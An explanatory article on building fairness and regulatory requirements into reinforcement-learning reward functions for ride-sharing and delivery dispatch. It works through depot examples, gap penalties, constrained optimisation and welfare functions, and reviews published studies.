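# Encoding fairness and regulatory constraints in reward functions for reinforcement learning

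## How a business metric becomes a reward, and where a fairness or legal rule can enter

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number, and acts again, and over many rounds it settles on the behaviour that earns the largest total. People write the rule that produces the number, called the reward function. In logistics, they usually start from something the operator already measures, such as revenue, cost or delivery time. A duty to serve every district, or to keep within a legal limit, affects what the program does only if somebody encodes it in the reward function or in the rules around the program.

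### One dispatcher, step by step

Zhao, Hu and Li (2026), in *RideGym*, describe a ride-sharing dispatcher fully enough to serve as an example. RideGym is a simulator for researchers and does not run a live fleet. At each step the dispatcher has a state, meaning the information it can act on: where each waiting request starts and ends, when it came in and for how many passengers, plus every car's position, speed, free seats and current trips. It then chooses an action, which is an assignment of requests to cars. Some cars may get nothing. The cars move, new requests arrive at random, and the reward function gives each car that took an order a score. In simplified form, for one order, the default is:

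> reward = β1 + β2 × distance × passengers − β3 × expected time to drop-off − β4 × extra time for orders already under way

The β1 and β2 terms represent the platform's revenue. The two time terms represent passenger satisfaction, which matters because unhappy passengers may not come back. The user sets the weights, and β4 is typically larger than β3 because passengers mind a growing delay more than a known one. A car with no new order scores zero, and the dispatcher's reward is the sum over all cars.

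In an invented example, β1 is 2, β2 is 1 per passenger-kilometre, β3 is 0.1 per minute, and one empty car is available. Two people going 5 km, who would arrive 20 minutes after their request, score 2 + 10 − 2 = 10. One person going 3 km from an outlying district, who would arrive 40 minutes after the request, scores 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the pair get the car. If the person from the outlying district would arrive 55 minutes after the request, the trip would score −0.5, and leaving the car empty would score higher. That person eventually withdraws the request, and the default formula has no term for withdrawn requests.

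The dispatcher is trained to account for future rewards as well as immediate ones. Its policy is the learned rule that chooses an action in each state, and training adjusts this rule to raise the expected discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards over the period, with later ones counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. In *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a rule that prioritized the highest fares earned more than the learned dispatchers overnight but less for most of the day, because it had sent drivers to places with few passengers. The learned dispatchers avoided such destinations, which raised income but presumably made it harder for passengers to get rides there.

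A company metric is easy to turn into a reward when it is a sum. A day's revenue is the sum of its fares, so the designer credits each fare to the step in which the dispatcher assigned the order, and the undiscounted rewards add up to the day's revenue. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) defines two rewards this way. The reward for driver income is the total price of the orders served in each batch, and the reward for passenger convenience is the negative of the total pickup distance. The distance reward alone is highest when the dispatcher serves nobody, so the stated objective also includes the share of orders completed.

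Reinforcement learning relies on the user to define the reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. This approach rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single number can encode only goals that people can compare and trade against each other. A designer who puts fairness into the reward therefore sets an exchange rate, such as how many minutes of delay count the same as a given amount of inequality, even if nobody thought about the rate.

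### Why fairness and law tend to come second

Business metrics often leave out fairness. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that designers of automated decision systems generally do not consider it, and RideGym's default reward also omits it. The reason is not always that fairness is hard to measure. *RideSkill* (2026), a ride-sharing system that uses a language model to improve its dispatch rules, builds its scoring formulas from metrics that include the inequality of driver incomes and the worst-off driver's total income, but none that split passengers by area or group. Older routing research has a similar focus on drivers. *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants* (2019) reports that equity in private-sector routing mostly concerns drivers and other staff. Customers and residents are considered later, if at all.

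Fairness is also mathematically difficult to encode as a reward, because a return is a sum and fairness depends on how that sum is distributed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Driver Vehicle Dispatching and Repositioning Problem* (2019), the platform aims to maximise the combined revenue of all drivers. Suppose one plan earns two drivers 100 each and another earns them 180 and 30. The second plan has the higher total, 210 to 200, and is therefore preferred, though no single assignment in it looks unfair. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual approach fails here because a fairness score over people's totals does not, in general, break down into separate rewards for each step. Which driver should get the next order depends on what both have earned so far, and RideGym's state does not include that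 information. A designer who wants the dispatcher to take past earnings into account must first add the running totals to the state.

A reward totaled over a short period can miss harms that develop later. Reuel and Ma's survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a learner that assigns work to a team and gives the best performer as many tasks as it can. In a parcel depot, this would be the fastest courier, who might burn out after some months. Zhao and Li (2025) test *Triple-BERT*, a ride-sharing dispatcher, on half-hour episodes, which are too short to capture exhaustion that builds over months. Rules can also change after training, and Siddique and colleagues point to regulatory changes that require compliance before the operator has time to retrain.

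The group data may also not exist. A RideGym order consists of places, times and a passenger count, so the dispatcher could compute service by district but not by race or disability. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), another survey, lists limited access to demographic data as an open problem, caused partly by privacy laws. Past exclusion makes the gap worse. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank, which never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a delivery firm that seldom serves a district has few records from which to estimate demand or travel times there.

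A reward can easily leave out a loss that the operator does not bear. The revenue formula for food couriers in *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) counts lateness only as the compensation that the platform pays. In an example with invented percentages, 20% of a $30 order goes to the courier, and 10% goes to the customer if the food is late. The platform keeps $24 if the food is on time and $21 if it is late. If the delay costs the customer $15 in spoiled food and a lost evening, the formula omits $12 of that loss. Sometimes a reward even counts a person's gain as a loss, as Triple-BERT's does by subtracting payouts to drivers.

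Finally, companies and researchers choose models by their headline results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) compares dispatchers for a live ride-hailing marketplace on completion rate, acceptance rate and total driver income. Different models do best on different measures, so the choice of measure largely determines which model is chosen, and none of the three measures shows how income is divided among drivers. Triple-BERT's headline results are an 11.95% improvement over the best earlier methods, 4.26% more orders served and pickup times about 22% shorter. Fairness appears in the ethics statement, which expresses a hope that later versions will include constraints to promote it.

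Outsiders can't easily establish how much harm follows in practice. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) finds earnings gaps in Chicago trip data and identifies the likely source as matching rules or regional fare structures, each of which would need a different remedy.

### The case for leaving the reward alone

One reply is that efficiency helps everyone. Zhao and Li argue that more sharing in their system means more people served, fewer vehicle miles and lower emissions per head. On a day of Manhattan ride data, the system served 88% of requests, against 80% for the best earlier method. Fairness can also benefit the organisation that adopts it. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2016) holds that attention to how work is shared brings organisations tangible benefits. Outside logistics, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey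 on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, report a test on 88,666 past job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. A learner that deliberately tried less familiar kinds of applicant more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic candidates selected and also improved the quality of the selection.

These gains are real, but they don't show that an efficient system will distribute them evenly. In the Manhattan test, average detours were longer under Triple-BERT than under the best earlier method (2.78 against 2.25), because the system bundled more orders together. Some passengers had longer trips so that others could get a ride. That may be acceptable, but the average doesn't show which passengers were affected. Weng's traffic-light experiment is more direct evidence. On one simulated crossing with eight lanes, a controller that minimised the average wait achieved 420.72 time steps but left some lanes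 waiting much longer than others. A controller with a fairness score spread the waits far more evenly and raised the average to 427.05, a loss of only 1.5% on the base metric (the "price of fairness").

The other reply is that rules belong outside the learner. RideGym already treats one rule this way, by never assigning a car more passengers than it has free seats, whatever the fare. Lee and colleagues give another argument for hard limits. A reinforcement learner has to explore, partly at random, so it may break a law before it has learned the penalty for doing so. This argument seems right for any rule that someone can check one action at a time. It does not apply to a rule about equal service over a month, because no single assignment breaks such a rule. Someone has to keep a running count of service, and either the learner or another program has to act on it.

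### What "fair" can mean

Group fairness requires a stated outcome to be similar across groups, such as districts, sexes or races. For a dispatcher the obvious outcome is the service rate, the share of a group's requests that it serves. Max-min fairness ignores the gap between groups and makes the worst-off group's outcome as good as possible. The two can disagree. Imagine two areas with 100 requests each and three feasible plans:

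| Requests served | Total | Gap | Worse-off area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 50 | 140 | 40 | 50 |
| 80 and 58 | 138 | 22 | 58 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 0 | 55 |

An operator focused on revenue would choose the top row. One using max-min would choose the middle row, and one requiring strict group fairness would choose the bottom row, even though both areas do worse there than in the middle row.

Both measures are open to objection. Gajane and colleagues note that a system can pass a test for race and a test for sex and still treat Black women badly, since neither test covers the combination. Max-min can require large sacrifices for tiny gains. Weng points out that it ranks an outcome where everyone has 1 above an outcome where one person has 0 and everyone else has 100. Many researchers therefore use a welfare function, a formula that combines several people's outcomes into one score and can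 give the worst-off extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

In reinforcement learning, individual fairness has a special meaning, which comes from *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016). The paper's rule uses Q*(s, a), the long-run return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Whenever Q*(s, a) is at least Q*(s, a′), the learner must choose a with at least as high a probability as a′. In the paper's example, an employer may not favour one applicant population over another unless hiring from it has the higher long-run value. The rule applies throughout learning, so it protects people who arrive early as much as those who arrive later.

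That protection can slow learning dramatically, which Jabbari and colleagues prove with a corridor of rooms. In every room the learner can step right to the next room or left back to the start. Each room gives a reward of one half, except that the last may give 1. If the last room also gives one half, the two moves are equally good and the rule requires equal probabilities. The learner cannot know which case it is in until it has seen the last room, so until then it has to toss a fair coin at every step. With 20 rooms it must go right 19 times in a row, which takes about a million tosses on average, whereas an ordinary learner would keep going right. In general the time grows exponentially with the number of states. A weaker version of the rule, which forbids only favouring a substantially worse action, avoids exponential growth in the number of states, but the time still grows exponentially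 with the learner's horizon.

A more basic limit is that the definition uses the reward itself to measure which action is better. If the reward is revenue and a district brings in little, a dispatcher can neglect the district and still fully satisfy the definition. Jabbari and colleagues call their requirement minimal, necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

Reuel and Ma found that fairness definitions across the field are highly inconsistent, and that some are mutually exclusive. They also found no structured way to pick one for a given application, and in practice the choice is often arbitrary.

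### Three kinds of legal requirement

Some legal requirements can be translated into numbers more faithfully than others. A numerical limit, such as a maximum number of driving hours or a cap on emissions, is nearly in the right form already, because someone can measure the quantity and compare it with the limit.

A prohibition rules out an action, such as entering a closed street, or the use of a piece of information, such as race, regardless of the reward. If a designer writes a prohibition as a penalty of 50, a learner that can gain 60 by breaking it will break it. Lee and colleagues see a further difficulty in non-discrimination law. US law has traditionally scrutinised the inputs to a decision, but a learner that is still experimenting can treat two people with identical inputs differently. The researchers think this could violate European non-discrimination law in some circumstances,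 and they describe the legal status of reinforcement learning in credit and insurance as unclear.

A procedural duty concerns how an organisation handles its decisions, such as explaining them, keeping records and letting people appeal. Gajane and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) as a reason why explanations matter legally. No reward term can fulfil such a duty, so even a dispatcher with equal service rates would still have to explain its decisions.

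### Where a requirement can enter

There are five places to put a requirement:

1. **The base metric.** The designer changes what the operator counts, for example requests served in place of fares collected.
2. **A penalty.** The designer subtracts an amount for each unfair or unlawful outcome, and the penalty weight sets how much.
3. **A constraint.** The reward stays as it is, and a separately counted cost must remain under a stated limit, a set-up known as a constrained Markov decision process.
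4. **A limit on actions.** The system removes forbidden choices before the dispatcher picks one, and where a check outside the learner does this, the check is a shield.
5. **A correction after the model.** The trained policy stays as it is, and another program adjusts its choices while it runs.

Real designs mix these. *HCRide* (2025), a ride-hailing dispatcher, puts passenger fairness in the reward and treats drivers' preferences as a constraint. *MIRACL* (2026), on supply chains, keeps profit, emissions and inequality of service as three separate scores, which at least keeps the trade-offs between them visible. Siddique and colleagues work at the last of the five places, adjusting the trained policy's action probabilities according to a learned estimate of each action's effect on fairness. This requires no retraining, but each group's rewards must be visible while the system runs, which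 brings back the problem of missing data.

Few of these methods appear to be in everyday use. In the survey by Gajane and colleagues, the chapter on real-world implementations includes several simulations and tests on past records, among them the hiring study. Two years later, Reuel and Ma listed gaps that still had to be closed before fair reinforcement learning could work in real systems. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* finds that most evaluations concern either recommendation systems or specific settings such as hiring, and that reinforcement learning often needs too much data for real-world use. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses simplified simulations built from what it calls the area's only well-established benchmark. Lee and colleagues (2026) also use synthetic data, and present their experiments as illustrations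 of a mechanism. By contrast, dispatch systems that learn to raise completion rates and income were already in use in a ride-hailing marketplace by 2022.

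## Worked example: a delivery depot serving two districts

Suppose a depot has 10 van-hours a day and serves two districts, each with 80 delivery requests a day. A van completes 10 deliveries an hour in the near district and 6 in the far one. Filling every request would take 21⅓ van-hours a day, so the depot has to turn many away.

Suppose the base metric is total deliveries. An hour yields more deliveries in the near district, so the best plan serves that district first. Eight hours produce 80 near deliveries, and the remaining two produce 12 far ones. The total is 92, with service rates of 100% in the near district and 15% in the far one.

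A spreadsheet could find this plan because the depot knows everything in advance. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when orders arrive unpredictably and a dispatcher has to decide each hour where to send each van. But a learner that maximized this reward perfectly would arrive at the same 80 and 12, so better training can't help the far district.

### A bonus for far deliveries

The obvious fix is to add a bonus *w* to the reward for each far delivery. An hour in the near district still earns 10, and an hour in the far district now earns 6 × (1 + *w*). The two rewards are equal when *w* is 2/3.

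Below that value, the best plan is still 80 and 12. At *w* = 0.6, for example, a far hour earns 9.6. At *w* = 0.7 a far hour earns 10.2, so all ten hours go to the far district and the best plan becomes 0 and 60. At exactly 2/3, every plan that uses all ten hours scores 100. No value of the bonus therefore makes a compromise between the two plans score higher than both.

This happens because the depot trades near deliveries for far ones at a constant rate. At a real depot, the last few deliveries in a district may take longer than the first. The best plan then shifts gradually as the bonus rises, though it can still jump wherever the trade-off is nearly constant.

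### Three compromises and their price

Three other rules do produce a compromise. The first sets a floor, such as a 40% service rate in the far district. The second is max-min fairness, which here means equal service. The third maximises the product of the two delivery counts, so a 1% gain in one district offsets a 1% loss in the other, and the best plan gives each district five hours.

The price of fairness is the share of the base metric that each plan gives up, compared with 92 deliveries:

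| Rule | Near | Far | Far service rate | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deliveries | 80 | 12 | 15% | 92 | 0% |
| Bonus above 2/3 | 0 | 60 | 75% | 60 | 34.8% |
| Far service rate of at least 40% | 46.7 | 32 | 40% | 78.7 | 14.5% |
| Max-min | 37.5 | 37.5 | 46.9% | 75 | 18.5% |
| Largest product | 50 | 30 | 37.5% | 80 | 13.0% |

(Fractions are averages over many days.)

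These losses in total deliveries depend on the roads as much as on the rule. If vans could make 9 deliveries an hour in the far district, the same 40% floor would reduce the total by only 1.6%. The losses also assume a fixed fleet. With another 3⅓ van-hours a day, the original depot could meet the floor without taking any deliveries from the near district. A learner that only assigns vans can't find that option, so somebody should check it before accepting a 14.5% loss.

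Somebody also has to choose the 40%. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, argue that people find it hard to specify such a trade-off in advance. Their system learns several policies for stakeholders to compare. At the depot, these would range from 80 near and 12 far deliveries to 0 near and 60 far, and each extra far delivery would lower the total by 2/3. In simulations of hiring and fraud detection, the system found fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance.

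### Penalising the gap

Many methods penalise the difference between groups. At the depot, this might mean subtracting *k* for each delivery by which one district leads the other. While the near district is ahead, a near delivery is worth 1 − *k* and a far one 1 + *k*, so a van-hour is worth the same in either district when *k* is 1/4. Below that value, the best plan is 80 near deliveries and 12 far ones. Above it, the best plan is 37.5 each, because the penalty would reverse if the far district took the lead. The plan still jumps, but to a much better split than 0 and 60.

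A penalty with a threshold gives finer control. Suppose the reward falls by *w* for each far delivery short of 32, with no penalty at 32 or above. Any *w* above 2/3 then yields 46.7 near deliveries and 32 far ones, so the designer doesn't need to know the exact exchange rate. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) tests a penalty like this, which applies only when unfairness exceeds a tolerated amount. To apply the penalty here, the dispatcher needs a running count of the day's far deliveries.

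A gap penalty can cause levelling down, where one district loses deliveries and the other gains none. If a road closure limits far deliveries to 12 and *k* is above 1, every near delivery after the twelfth lowers the score. The best plan then delivers 12 parcels to each district and leaves the vans idle, for a total of 24 instead of 92. The near district loses 68 deliveries.

Something similar may have happened in a test of Fair-PPO, a method from La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common training method that changes a policy in small steps. Fair-PPO adds a penalty with two parts:

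> penalty = α × gap in rewards so far + β × gap in predicted future rewards

The researchers tested it in a simulated berry-growing game in which half the players could move only every second turn, to represent an impairment. The best settings cut the gap in rewards between slow and fast players by 50–60%.

In the four fairest runs with this penalty, the fast players lost 45–56% of their rewards, and the slow players, whom the penalty was presumably meant to help, lost 44–53%. La Malfa and colleagues present the similar losses as a shared sacrifice, but the gap may have shrunk largely because everyone had less. In one of the four runs, both groups lost 47%, which also shrinks the gap by 47% but leaves the slow players just as far behind in proportion.

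Another version of the penalty compared players' rewards with and without the handicap. One setting raised the slow players' rewards by 18% and the fast players' by 5%. Its measured unfairness was 0.41, compared with 0.25 in that version's fairest run, but I think it was the better result for the slow players.

Choosing the weights also took trial and error. Larger values of α and β did not reliably reduce the gap, which was smallest at α = 0 and β = 0.25.

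La Malfa and colleagues (2026) later published a version that compares group averages and adds a simulated hospital, where three programs route patients, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. Its results are fairer than ordinary PPO's and similar to those of other fair-learning algorithms, with some loss of efficiency. Inequality across the whole population, measured by the Gini index, did not increase. That index stays the same if everyone's reward halves, so it can't rule out that the gap between groups narrowed because rewards fell.

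### Rewarding each step's contribution to welfare

The product and max-min rules are welfare functions, which score the day's totals, whereas a reinforcement learner needs a number after every step. The steering method of Siddique and colleagues solves this by keeping running totals and rewarding each step with the change in welfare:

> reward for a step = welfare after the step − welfare before it

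Over a day, these rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare. Suppose the depot uses the product rule and has made 30 near deliveries and 10 far ones, for a product of 300. Another hour in the far district would raise the product to 30 × 16 = 480, a reward of 180. An hour in the near district would raise it to 40 × 10 = 400, a reward of 100. If the counts were reversed, the near hour would earn 300 and the far hour 60. The state has to include the totals because the reward for each choice depends on them.

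The product is awkward at the start because it stays at zero until both districts have had a delivery. Some researchers use its logarithm, which ranks positive outcomes in the same order and turns the product into a sum. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) use log payoffs this way in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* to train several learners to cooperate more fairly.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the depot's 80 and 12 score 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 80 = 25.6, while equal service at 37.5 each scores 37.5. The score rises when either district gains, and when a delivery moves from the better-off district to the worse-off one without reversing their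 order. It does not depend on which district is which. At the depot, however, the function behaves like the gap penalty. The best plan jumps from 80 and 12 to equal service once the larger weight passes 5/8, so a designer who wants something in between needs the product rule or a floor.

The steering method also uses this welfare function. It multiplies the trained policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated effect on welfare. This adds little probability to an action that the policy almost never takes. If the trained dispatcher sends a van to the far district 0.1% of the time, and that action has a welfare score of +1 while the alternative has a score of −1, steering at a strength of 1 raises the figure to only about 0.7%.

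A simulated harvest with four crops seems to show this weakness. These are the average rewards:

| Training | Total | Worst crop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO for total reward | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same policy with steering | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO for Gini welfare from the start | 483 | 52 |

Steering raised the total, so the original policy had not reached the maximum it was trained for. But steering also left the worst crop with practically nothing. Training for welfare from the start was not reliable either, since with another learning algorithm, A2C, it left the worst crop at zero. Steering did much better in a simulation of sea otters and abalone, where it produced the most even populations and the highest minimum. Steering may therefore suit policies that already give every group something.

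### A service floor as a constraint

Formally, a constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy π that solves

> maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. At the depot, the reward is 1 per delivery and the cost is 1 per unserved far request. A 40% service rate means at most 48 unserved requests, so d = 48.

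The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the two parts in a formula called the Lagrangian:

> L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit and can't be negative. For the depot, its correct value is 2/3. One more far delivery takes a sixth of an hour, in which a van could have made 1⅔ near deliveries, so the total falls by 2/3. The plan also switched when the bonus reached 2/3.

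A penalty and a constraint therefore involve the same trade-off. A designer using a penalty chooses its weight and then finds out what service rate results, whereas a constraint fixes the service rate and so determines the equivalent penalty weight. A constraint seems better suited to legal limits, which usually state a quantity, but the designer can set an unreasonable floor without realizing it. A 75% floor would end all service to the near district, and an 80% floor would be impossible because it requires 64 far deliveries and the vans can make only 60.

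Training usually alternates between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
2. Measure the cost, then raise λ if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero.

Suppose λ starts at 0, rises by 0.01 for each far delivery below the floor, and falls by 0.01 for each one above it. The first plan is 80 and 12, which is 20 far deliveries short, so λ rises to 0.2, then to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over the next three rounds. Because 0.8 is above 2/3, the plan flips to 0 and 60. That is 28 far deliveries over the floor, so λ falls to 0.52 and the plan flips back.

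The process settles into a cycle of twelve rounds, seven with 80 and 12 and five with 0 and 60. The cycle averages 46.7 and 32, which is the right answer, but no single round produces it. Smaller adjustments don't stop the plan from flipping, even at a tenth of the size, where λ stays within 0.03 of 2/3. Real learners change their policies gradually, which makes the swings smaller but may not end them. A company that deploys the last policy could therefore get a bad one.

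In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization, an influential attempt to control this. Each update searches for a better policy close to the current one that also satisfies an approximation of the constraint. At the depot, it would move a few deliveries at a time towards the far district and stop near 32. Its guarantee allows some violation, and in practice it depends on estimates from a limited number of trial runs.

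### Adaptive prices in recent systems

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, apply the alternating method to a team of three simulated hospital workers who must resuscitate a patient. They measure how evenly the workers share tasks with Jain's fairness index:

> index = (sum of workloads)² ÷ (number of workers × sum of squared workloads)

The index is 1 when all three team members do the same amount of work and 1/3 when one does everything. Without a fairness term, the index averaged 0.33 and the team completed 83% of resuscitations. Fixed penalties of 10 and 30 raised the index to only 0.43 and 0.47. With an adaptive multiplier and a target of 0.85, the index reached 0.93 and the team completed 86% of resuscitations, slightly more than the team with no fairness term.

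Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. With a target of 0.75, the reported average was 0.67, but if 99% of test episodes met the target, as reported, the average would have been at least 0.74. With a target of 0.85, λ ended at its maximum of 20 in every run, which normally means the policy still violates the constraint. One possible reason is that training counts fairness throughout an episode, including the first moments, when only one worker has done anything, while the test measures it at the end. The large improvement at 0.85 is still encouraging, but it comes from five runs of one simulated task.

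The same training can also apply to a learned reward. Developers of language models often collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO; Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a constraint to the reward model's training. In one version, the average probability that the reward model assigns to the preferred answer must be similar across groups, such as sexes. A multiplier rises when the gap is too large.

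FARO returns an average of the models from all rounds, and the depot's twelve-round cycle shows why this might help. The analogy is imperfect because averaging the parameters of neural networks is not the same as averaging their behaviour. The theoretical guarantee also weakens when the smallest group has few examples, so FARO still needs data about minorities.

Choi and colleagues tested three small language models on BBQ, a set of questions that can reveal stereotyping. On questions that gave too little information to answer, the bias score of Gemma-2-2b fell from 14.73 to 6.81, while its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The best versions lowered bias from 11.91 to 9.01 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.44 to 8.04 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In these tests, the reward model chose among the possible answers. The researchers prove that the reward model's fairness carries over to a language model trained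 on its scores, but their BBQ experiments did not cover that step.

### Limits that hold only on average

The best policy under a constraint may have to be random. Suppose each van-hour must go entirely to one district. Five hours each gives 50 for the near district and 30 for the far one, which misses the floor of 32. Four near hours and six far ones give 40 and 36, which meets the floor with a total of 76. The depot can do better by fixing four near hours and five far ones, then assigning the tenth at random, with probability 2/3 of going to the near district. This gives 46.7 and 32 on average, for a total of 78.7.

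This is an instance of a general result in Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If a finite problem has one constraint and at least one policy satisfies it, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. Siddique, Li and Cao prove a related result for welfare functions, that a randomised policy can be fairer than every deterministic one.

The constraint applies only to the expected total, so the depot could get the same averages by running the 80 and 12 plan on seven days out of twelve and the 0 and 60 plan on the other five. In the constrained problem, this is as good as drawing lots for one hour a day. The difference matters greatly to residents, because the near district would get no deliveries on five days out of twelve.

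Welfare functions raise the same issue. Under the seven-and-five schedule, the product of the average deliveries is 46.7 × 32, or about 1,493. The average of the daily products is 560, because the product is zero on every day that the near district gets nothing. Siddique and colleagues argue for measuring the welfare of the averages, but the step rewards in their method add up to the welfare of each day. For parcels, the daily measure seems better, since a household that needs medicine today gains little from a good monthly average. A designer who wants a floor to hold every day has to specify that, for example by counting each day below 32 as a violation.

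### What one reward cannot express

These difficulties have contributed to a wider debate about whether a single reward can express every goal. The debate mostly concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a task and construct it if so.

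In a depot version of one counterexample, a van must visit the far district on either Monday or Tuesday, but not both. The state records only the day, so a reward that makes both schedules optimal must make the far trip as good as the near trip on each day. But then two far trips, or none, are also optimal, so the reward does not express the task.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three other kinds of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a modal task might require that the depot always be able to reach far customers within an hour, even on days when none of them order anything.

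Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reasonably reply that an ordinary reward works in the Monday-or-Tuesday case if Tuesday's state also records where the van went on Monday. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes the general point that any goal satisfying four standard axioms of rational preference has a reward, if the reward may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over time.

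Constraints on averages are harder to accommodate, because they can violate the standard axioms themselves. One axiom, independence, holds that if A is better than B, then mixing each with the same third option C should not reverse the order. Take the depot's floor of 32 far deliveries on average:

| Option | Near | Far | Total | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 76 | Yes |
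| B | 80 | 12 | 92 | No |
| Half A, half C | 20 | 48 | 68 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 40 | 36 | 76 | Yes |

C is the plan with 0 and 60. A is better than B because B breaks the floor. If a coin toss instead chooses between A and C, or between B and C, both mixtures meet the floor, and the one with B is better because its total is higher. No reward function can reproduce this reversal in a learner that maximises expected total reward, even if the function uses a complete record of the day.

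*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* concludes that constrained problems do not always fit its definition of a goal. A defender of the hypothesis can go further and call the reversal a fault in the constraint, arguing that if far deliveries matter, they should matter at some rate and not suddenly become worthless at 32. That is a fair criticism of an arbitrary target, but it is less persuasive for a legal duty, since an operator can't excuse a breach by pointing to extra parcels delivered elsewhere.

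The designer can often avoid the problem by applying the floor to actual deliveries over a stated period, such as a month. A dispatcher whose state includes the month's running count of deliveries can learn from an ordinary reward that subtracts a penalty if the month ends below the floor. The penalty has to be large enough, and the dispatcher may have trouble connecting a bad result at the end of the month with a choice it made on the second day.

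## Same-day delivery: which neighbourhoods get served

A dispatcher learns more easily from a reward after every order than from one penalty at the end of the month. *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) designs an order-by-order reward for regional fairness and tests it on a simulated delivery service. The problem came from a 2016 dispute in which critics accused Amazon of leaving certain minority neighbourhoods out of its same-day delivery area. Amazon said the main reasons were that few members of Prime, its paid subscription, lived there and that the neighbourhoods were far from its warehouse.

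### Accepting or refusing each order

In the simulation, vans run from 8 am to 4 pm, and customers place about 500 orders a day, the last of them by 3 pm. The dispatcher must accept or refuse each order for same-day delivery as it arrives, and the decision is final. Vans must deliver accepted orders within four hours. Vans load only at the depot and finish each round before returning, so the dispatcher can add a new order only to a round that has not started.

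A reward that counts only deliveries favours customers who need little driving, as at the constructed depot. Here, those customers tend to live near the depot or near one another.

The state includes the time, the new order, the accepted parcels still at the depot and each van's next planned round. It also includes the number of orders received and accepted so far in each region. The action is to refuse the order or give it to one of the vans. A fixed routing rule then inserts the new stop wherever it adds the least time, provided the van can still meet every deadline. With three vans, the learner compares at most four options.

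The researchers wanted a policy that maximises the expected value of

> (1 − α) × overall service rate + α × lowest regional service rate

The weight α runs from 0, which ignores fairness, to 1, which is pure max-min fairness. Chen and colleagues measured fairness by the lowest service rate in any region rather than by the gap between regions, because a policy could close the gap just by cutting service to the better-served regions.

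### A reward that fades during the day

The learner trained badly when the reward for each order was the change it made to that score. This is the natural reward to use, and the steering method similarly rewards each step's change in welfare.

The problem is that a region's acceptance rate changes a lot when it has had few orders and hardly at all when it has had many. Suppose the dispatcher has accepted the only order from Region 1 and four of five from Region 2, and a second order arrives from Region 1. With α at 0.5, the reward is about 0.012 for accepting it and −0.210 for refusing it. Later, once a region has had 70 of 100 orders accepted, one more acceptance raises its rate by only 0.003. The rewards are therefore erratic in the morning and almost zero by the afternoon, when the dispatcher still has decisions to make.

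Chen and colleagues replaced the changing denominators with the number of orders each region normally places in a day. Their new reward has three cases:

- Refusing an order earns 0.
- Accepting an order earns 1 − α if its region is not the one furthest behind.
- Accepting an order from the region furthest behind earns 1 − α, plus α × (the whole city's expected orders ÷ that region's expected orders).

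With α at 0.5 and two regions that each expect 250 orders, an order from the lagging region earns a reward of 1.5 and an order from the other region earns 0.5. If the lagging region expects only 100 of the city's 500 orders, each of its orders earns 3, because each one changes the region's rate more.

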